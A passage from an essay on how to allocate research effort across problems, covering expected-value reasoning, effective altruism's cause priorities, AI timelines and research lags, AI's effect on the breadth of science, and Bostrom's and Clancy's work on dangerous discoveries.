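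In other cases doubt has the opposite effect. If a problem has a 1 per cent chance of having weight 10,000 and otherwise has no weight, its expected weight is 100, so it should receive 100 times as many people as a problem whose weight is certainly 1. Someone following this rule would send nearly everyone to the first problem, despite being 99 per cent sure that the effort will be wasted. Critics see this reasoning as committing a whole community to a guess. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* argues that professional risk managers don't rely on such simple calculations of expected value, and recommends that effective altruists borrow methods that governments use for decisions under deep uncertainty.

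This disagreement affects real rankings of problems. 80,000 Hours says its willingness to back work that may well achieve nothing is one of the most controversial influences on its list. It also gives great weight to future generations and to the chance that AGI will arrive soon. It says that without these and similar assumptions, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and global health might come first for someone who gave no moral weight to animals. Research can narrow the disagreement about AGI, but it can't settle how much people should care about animals. A community whose members disagree about values therefore has a reason to spread its effort even if they all agree on the facts.

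### How broad should the movement be?

Koehler (2020), in *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities*, reports that many of 80,000 Hours' advisers guessed that 5 to 20 per cent of effective altruists' resources should go to issues the community had not been much involved in, such as conflict between great powers, voting reform and the governance of outer space. The community was then well below that share. The advisers gave no calculation, but their guess is compatible with the proportional rule. If the unexplored issues together carried 5 to 20 per cent of the total expected weight, they should get that share of the people, and the value of information would be a reason to go somewhat higher.

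In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues that it should work on a wider range of causes. He lists five existing ones: global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work such as building the movement. His illustrative new list has 16 causes. The additions include the welfare of AI systems, the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, AI-driven persuasion and the preservation of democracy. He wants about 15 per cent of people in the movement to work mainly on causes outside the existing five for now, rising to 30 per cent or more.

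MacAskill believes that the AI-related problems outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two. By the proportional rule, they should then get at least as many people. The lower starting figure makes sense because the newer areas have too few organisations, training programmes and jobs to absorb many people at once. He expects most interested people to take other jobs first and move when the area is ready. He also points out that ordinary incentives already draw people to technical AI safety, where some employers pay starting salaries of around $1 million a year.

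MacAskill's list covers many problems but depends heavily on one forecast about AI. If AI progress stalls, most of the 11 additions will become less urgent together, much as five drugs aimed at the same protein can all fail for one reason. MacAskill recognises this possibility and treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years. The same limit applies to 80,000 Hours, which has narrowed its own research. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes the addition of profiles of several AI-related problems. Anyone who wants to guard against a wrong forecast about AI needs to keep people working on problems that would matter just as much if AI progress stalled.

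### Work that doesn't fit the test

In *Notes on effective altruism*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2022) credits the movement with a remarkable amount of direct good. But he thinks its members neglect creative work and work whose value is "illegible", meaning hard to set out in a form others can check. He also thinks the movement is too centralised.

The first objection is serious for research. A study of how algae swim towards light would have scored badly on the three-part test in 1980. An assessor couldn't have said which problem it addressed, and so couldn't have estimated the scale of that problem or the share that doubling the effort would solve. 80,000 Hours concedes that it is hard to say how many people a breakthrough in physics will eventually help, and warns against concluding that such breakthroughs don't matter. Assessors who have an estimate for malaria and none for algae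 will still tend to choose malaria. But Nielsen's objection gives them no way to tell which projects deserve support when their value is hard to estimate, and many such projects are worthless.

Centralised funding makes the neglect worse. According to *Doing good together*, Coefficient Giving provides most of effective altruism's funding. If its staff overlook a kind of work, few others in the movement can pay for it. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, agrees that more diverse funding would be better. Several funders with different tastes could support hard-to-measure work without agreeing on how to measure it.

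David Manheim worries about the opposite mistake in *Interesting vs. Important Work*, arguing that effective altruists should suspect any claim that the most enjoyable topics are also the most valuable. Almost everyone is at least slightly drawn to interesting or prestigious work, so it attracts more people than it should, and the next person adds less. By the logarithmic rule, if a topic deserves 100 people and attracts 300, an extra person there does a third as much good as on a properly staffed topic. Manheim admits that he enjoyed writing a paper on the limits to value in a finite universe more than promoting state legislation on laboratory accidents, and implies that the legislation mattered more.

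Manheim's examples of interesting topics included infinite ethics, which concerns moral choices when the value at stake may be infinite, and theoretical AI safety. Commenters replied that hardly anyone was doing this work, estimating that infinite ethics had between one and five full-time researchers and theoretical AI safety perhaps 20 to 100. Manheim answered that he was more concerned about where the movement was heading as it grew, and that even one person on infinite ethics was too many. The estimates are good evidence that these topics were not yet crowded. One commenter also disputed the mechanism, saying that abstract work had brought less status than forecasting.

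Manheim's argument is more plausible for science as a whole. Polanyi openly listed a subject's intrinsic interest among the standards scientists use to judge work. Interest has some value as a signal, since puzzles often attract experts who sense that existing theory is missing something. But scientists who enjoy a subject are poor judges of whether more people should work on it.

### "It may prove useful"

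Almost any project may prove useful one day, so this possibility, which defenders of odd projects often cite, can't justify a project by itself. If the chance of an unexpected benefit is the same everywhere, it gives no reason to study algae rather than prime numbers, or either of them rather than malaria.

Unforeseen benefits make the differences between problems smaller, as spillovers between diseases do. If the foreseeable benefits of two projects are 10,000 and 1, and each also brings unforeseen benefits worth 100 on average, the first project's advantage falls from 10,000 times to 100 times. This is why 80,000 Hours refused to take its largest scores literally. The first project is still far better, and anyone who ranks the second higher would have to show that its unforeseen benefits are likely to be much larger than the first's.

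People can sometimes give reasons of that kind. A measuring technique that a dozen fields could use is more likely to help somewhere than a result that only one specialist needs. A subject that few people have examined may hold easier discoveries than a crowded one. Hegemann's group could have pointed to the surprisingly fast current in their algae without foreseeing optogenetics. A reviewer could have compared each of these reasons with those behind a rival proposal.

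A small chance of a large benefit may justify two years of a graduate student's time but not a $5.9 billion accelerator. Since nobody can foresee all the uses of a discovery, anyone who says it may prove useful should also accept that it may prove harmful.

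## Do short deadlines and dangerous discoveries change the answer?

If a funder discounts later benefits by 3 per cent a year, a result that arrives in 25 years is still worth about half as much as the same result today. But some people expect an event, such as a catastrophe or the arrival of very powerful AI, after which the result would hardly matter. They therefore see research as having a deadline, although nobody knows when it will be.

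### Arriving in time

Suppose the event has a constant yearly hazard, h, meaning that it is equally likely to happen in any year if it hasn't happened already. If research takes L years to become useful, the chance that it does so before the event is

P = e^(−h × L)

In Project Hindsight, directed science took a median of nine years to enter a weapon's design, while the undirected research in TRACES was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Lags of nine and 25 years give these chances:

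| Yearly hazard | Chance of arriving in time, 9-year lag | Chance of arriving in time, 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 61% |
| 5% | 64% | 29% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |

If the hazard is 2 per cent, the faster research is about 1.4 times as likely as the slower research to arrive in time. If it is 10 per cent, the faster research is five times as likely, so the slower research would have to produce five times the benefit to be worth the same.

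A short deadline weakens the case for undirected research, which tends to be slow. It equally weakens the case for a directed programme on a problem that nobody knows how to attack, but not the case for trying several approaches at once. Suppose three approaches to a problem each take five years and each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success. With 15 years, one team can try them in turn and has a 66 per cent chance of solving the problem. With only five years, one team can try just one approach, so it takes three teams working at once to have the same chance.

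Uncertainty about the hazard also matters. If 2 and 10 per cent seem equally likely, the 25-year research has about a 34 per cent chance of arriving in time, which is the average of its chances under the two hazards, 61 and 8 per cent. Averaging the hazards first, to 6 per cent, would give a chance of only 22 per cent. This is too low because slow research helps mainly if the event comes late, and averaging the hazards gives that possibility too little weight.

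The formula treats late results as worthless, which is right if the event is human extinction. If the event is the arrival of AI that can do research by itself, a late result may still be useful, though the AI might soon have produced it anyway.

### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considered when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how best to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find out that a different kind mattered more, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. The same ten years would do more good later, when people understand the threat better.

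Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Early training is useful for more years. Money invested at a few per cent a year can pay for twice as much labour two or three decades later, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before. If a solution needs ten successive steps of two years each, somebody must start 20 years ahead, however many people join later. Ord was least certain about serial depth.

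Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. These figures are guesses, and they depend on his assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which he took from a survey of experts. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

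Applied to a research portfolio, Ord's argument favours starting broad and concentrating later. Bush's committee did something similar when it gave universities small contracts before paying for five large routes to an atomic bomb. The argument could also support undirected research early on, though Ord doesn't discuss this. General knowledge, like money and trained people, can be used on whichever problem turns out to matter, if there is time.

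### If AI arrives soon

Many forecasters now expect far less time than Ord assumed in 2014. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly that a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They shortened their forecasts after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and said it would not be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one.

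If these forecasts are right and such systems quickly transform the world, even a nine-year lag is far too long. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues against planning around any single date, because well-informed people disagree too much. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three to 100 years away. On a smooth curve through those figures, research with a 25-year lag would have about a one-in-three chance of arriving in time.

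Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have any influence keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, including foundational research and founding new fields. He wrote this eight months before Lifland and colleagues' update. METR's estimate would be a reason to bring his dates forward, but it wouldn't remove the case for some slow projects unless it also settled the disagreement.

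AI may shorten research lags as well as deadlines. In the formula, the chance of arriving in time depends only on the product of hazard and lag, so it stays the same if AI doubles the hazard and halves the lag. METR's estimate is evidence that AI can speed up research, but it comes from AI development, where researchers can run many of their experiments on computers. Suppose that 10 of the 25 years go on research and the other 15 on trials, factories and persuading people to use the result. If AI makes the research five times as fast, the total lag falls to 17 years. At a hazard of 10 per cent, the chance of arriving in time then rises from 8 to 18 per cent, which is still low.

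AI could do more to shorten delays in which a finding sits unused. The first light-sensitive microbial protein was known for decades before neuroscientists tried it. A program that can search the literature of every field might have identified it as useful to them much sooner.

### More papers on fewer topics

There is some evidence that scientists who use AI cover less ground as a group. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to tell from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its answers against experts' answers. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times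 as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide a region random batches of papers covered. The median width was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were crowding around popular results without building on each other's work.

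Hao and colleagues identified the supply of data as the most likely cause of this pattern. Scientists can use AI most easily where large datasets exist, so AI research concentrates there. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders explained almost none of the pattern.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest can still cover everything they covered before. The narrowing would matter much more if most scientists adopted AI and moved to topics with plentiful data. Hao and colleagues caution that they can't fully establish cause and effect, although AI users kept their advantage in papers and citations when compared with scientists who had similar early careers. Most of the period they studied came before large language models, so the results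 are a weaker guide to the effects of the latest systems.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though much depends on how scientists use it. Each paper can combine ideas in a new way even if the papers as a group crowd into the same areas. If missing data is the main obstacle, a funder who wants AI to widen the range of research could pay for measurements in neglected subjects.

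### An urn of inventions

Faster research may also bring dangerous discoveries sooner. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people can't uninvent a technology.

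In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, every explanation would have spread the secret, and others would have worked it out anyway.

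Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments get far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

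If nobody can guess a ball's colour before drawing it, the risk of a black ball is no reason to prefer one research portfolio to another of the same size. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, 5,000 draws have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one black ball, whether they come from one field or fifty. The only way to reduce the danger is to draw less often, but Bostrom thinks stopping invention altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.

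He recommends changing the order in which inventions arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Order can matter even if people eventually invent everything possible. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and the defence against it in year 26. If each year between them carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 6 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by four years cuts the risk to 2 per cent. Making all research 20 per cent faster shortens the gap only from six years to five, so the risk is still about 5 per cent, and it comes sooner.

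Bostrom concedes that the principle makes no sense if each ball's colour is a complete surprise. He therefore supposes that the balls have textures that give some clue to their colours, and that strings tie some balls together, so drawing one pulls out others. His advice includes avoiding work on bioweapons and on using lasers to enrich uranium, thinking carefully before improving machines that make DNA, and supporting better ways to detect disease outbreaks.

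Avoiding a few dangerous subjects is a way of directing research, but a funder can do it and still support thousands of others. It offers only partial protection. Bostrom argues that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that such surveillance would not help even if such inventions are waiting to be discovered.

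### The returns to a year of science

Bostrom doesn't estimate whether science in general still does more good than harm. The economist Matt Clancy tried to in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). The paper compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. Clancy wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and later worked on the study of a smaller NIH.

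Clancy assumed that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent and provides about 56 per cent of a year's normal gain in life expectancy. These benefits take 74 years to arrive, because science takes 20 years to become technology in the richest countries and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. The harm comes much sooner. In the model, small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses around 2038, and a year of science brings this "time of perils" forward by a year. Clancy also assumed a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, most likely because of AI, that past trends are no longer useful for forecasting the effects of science.

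Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-term questions. The superforecasters' answers implied an extra 0.0021 per cent chance of death per person per year, and the biosecurity experts' implied 0.0385 per cent. By comparison, COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021. Science would do more harm than good only if the extra risk exceeded about 0.13 to 0.15 per cent.

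Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does 48 to 331 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He prefers an estimate of about 60. Much of the range comes from different assumptions about how long health gains last and whether people who would otherwise never have been born count as a benefit.

Those figures leave out the risk of extinction, which can change the answer. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent during the time of perils, and the superforecasters' implied a risk more than 100 times smaller. If the experts are right, pausing science would be better as long as humanity's longer-term future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, that future would have to be worth at least 20,000 years of present welfare for a pause to be better.

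Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. He suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general, partly because the participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of unrelated disasters such as asteroid strikes. Even if the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the crucial discoveries have already been published, so that slowing science would no longer help, and another even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25, 50 and 50 per cent gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. Clancy acknowledges that the losses in that 6 per cent of cases could still outweigh the gains in all the others. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

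The estimate also depends on how soon radical change might come. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of such change, past trends have a 22 per cent chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive. At 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 2,400. The harms begin after only 15 years, so their expected size shrinks much less. Putting 10 per cent into Clancy's simpler formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the break-even risk to roughly 0.0004 per cent a year, which is below even the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy's favourable result is therefore not reliable for anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon. That doesn't establish the opposite result, because AI might also shorten the 74-year lag, and some people in rich countries would benefit long before the average person does.

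### Can anyone see harm coming?

Defenders of undirected research say that nobody can foresee its benefits. If they are right, probably nobody can foresee its harms either, and a funder would have no basis for avoiding dangerous projects. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to this view in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes. He wrote that helpful and dangerous techniques are so entangled that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

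But forecasts of harm have the same limits as forecasts of benefit. People often can't say what an early discovery will lead to, but they can judge a project much better once it is close to use. Nobody studying radioactivity in 1900 could have known that the work would lead to a bomb. By 1933 Szilard could see the possibility, even though Rutherford, the leading expert, dismissed the related idea of useful atomic energy. By 1940 a government committee was paying for research on it. Most of Bostrom's examples of work to avoid are also close to application.

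Suppose one project in 1,000 is dangerous. If a review of work near application catches 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, it stops about 63 projects for each dangerous one it catches. If a review at the earliest stage catches only 20 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the safe ones, it stops about 750. These figures are invented, but restricting basic research will block a great deal of harmless work unless early reviewers are far better at predicting danger than grant panels have been at predicting success.

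Waiting until a technology's dangers are clear is also risky, because by then the knowledge may have spread too far to contain. In 1980 David Collingridge, whom Bostrom cites, described this dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. The links between discoveries, which Bostrom pictures as strings between the balls in his urn, make the problem worse, since a harmless-looking result may leave only a short and obvious step to a dangerous one.

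Closeness to application also helps reviewers foresee deliberate misuse more than side effects. A reviewer can ask what a terrorist would do with a method for altering viruses. But manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for more than 40 years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Rowland had begun studying the gases because he was curious about what happened to them in the atmosphere.

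That case is a good argument for breadth. A funder can pay people to work on a known danger, but an unknown one will be found only if someone is studying the right subject for another reason. A country that moved all its atmospheric chemists to one urgent problem might have learned about the danger to the ozone layer years later. Like the breakthroughs, though, this is a success story, and a funder can't use it to work out how many chemists to employ.

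Finding a danger does not always make people safer. Rowland and Molina could publish their warning because nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer. Someone who discovers an easy way to make a lethal virus faces Szilard's problem, since the evidence that would persuade others to act may also show people how to make the virus.
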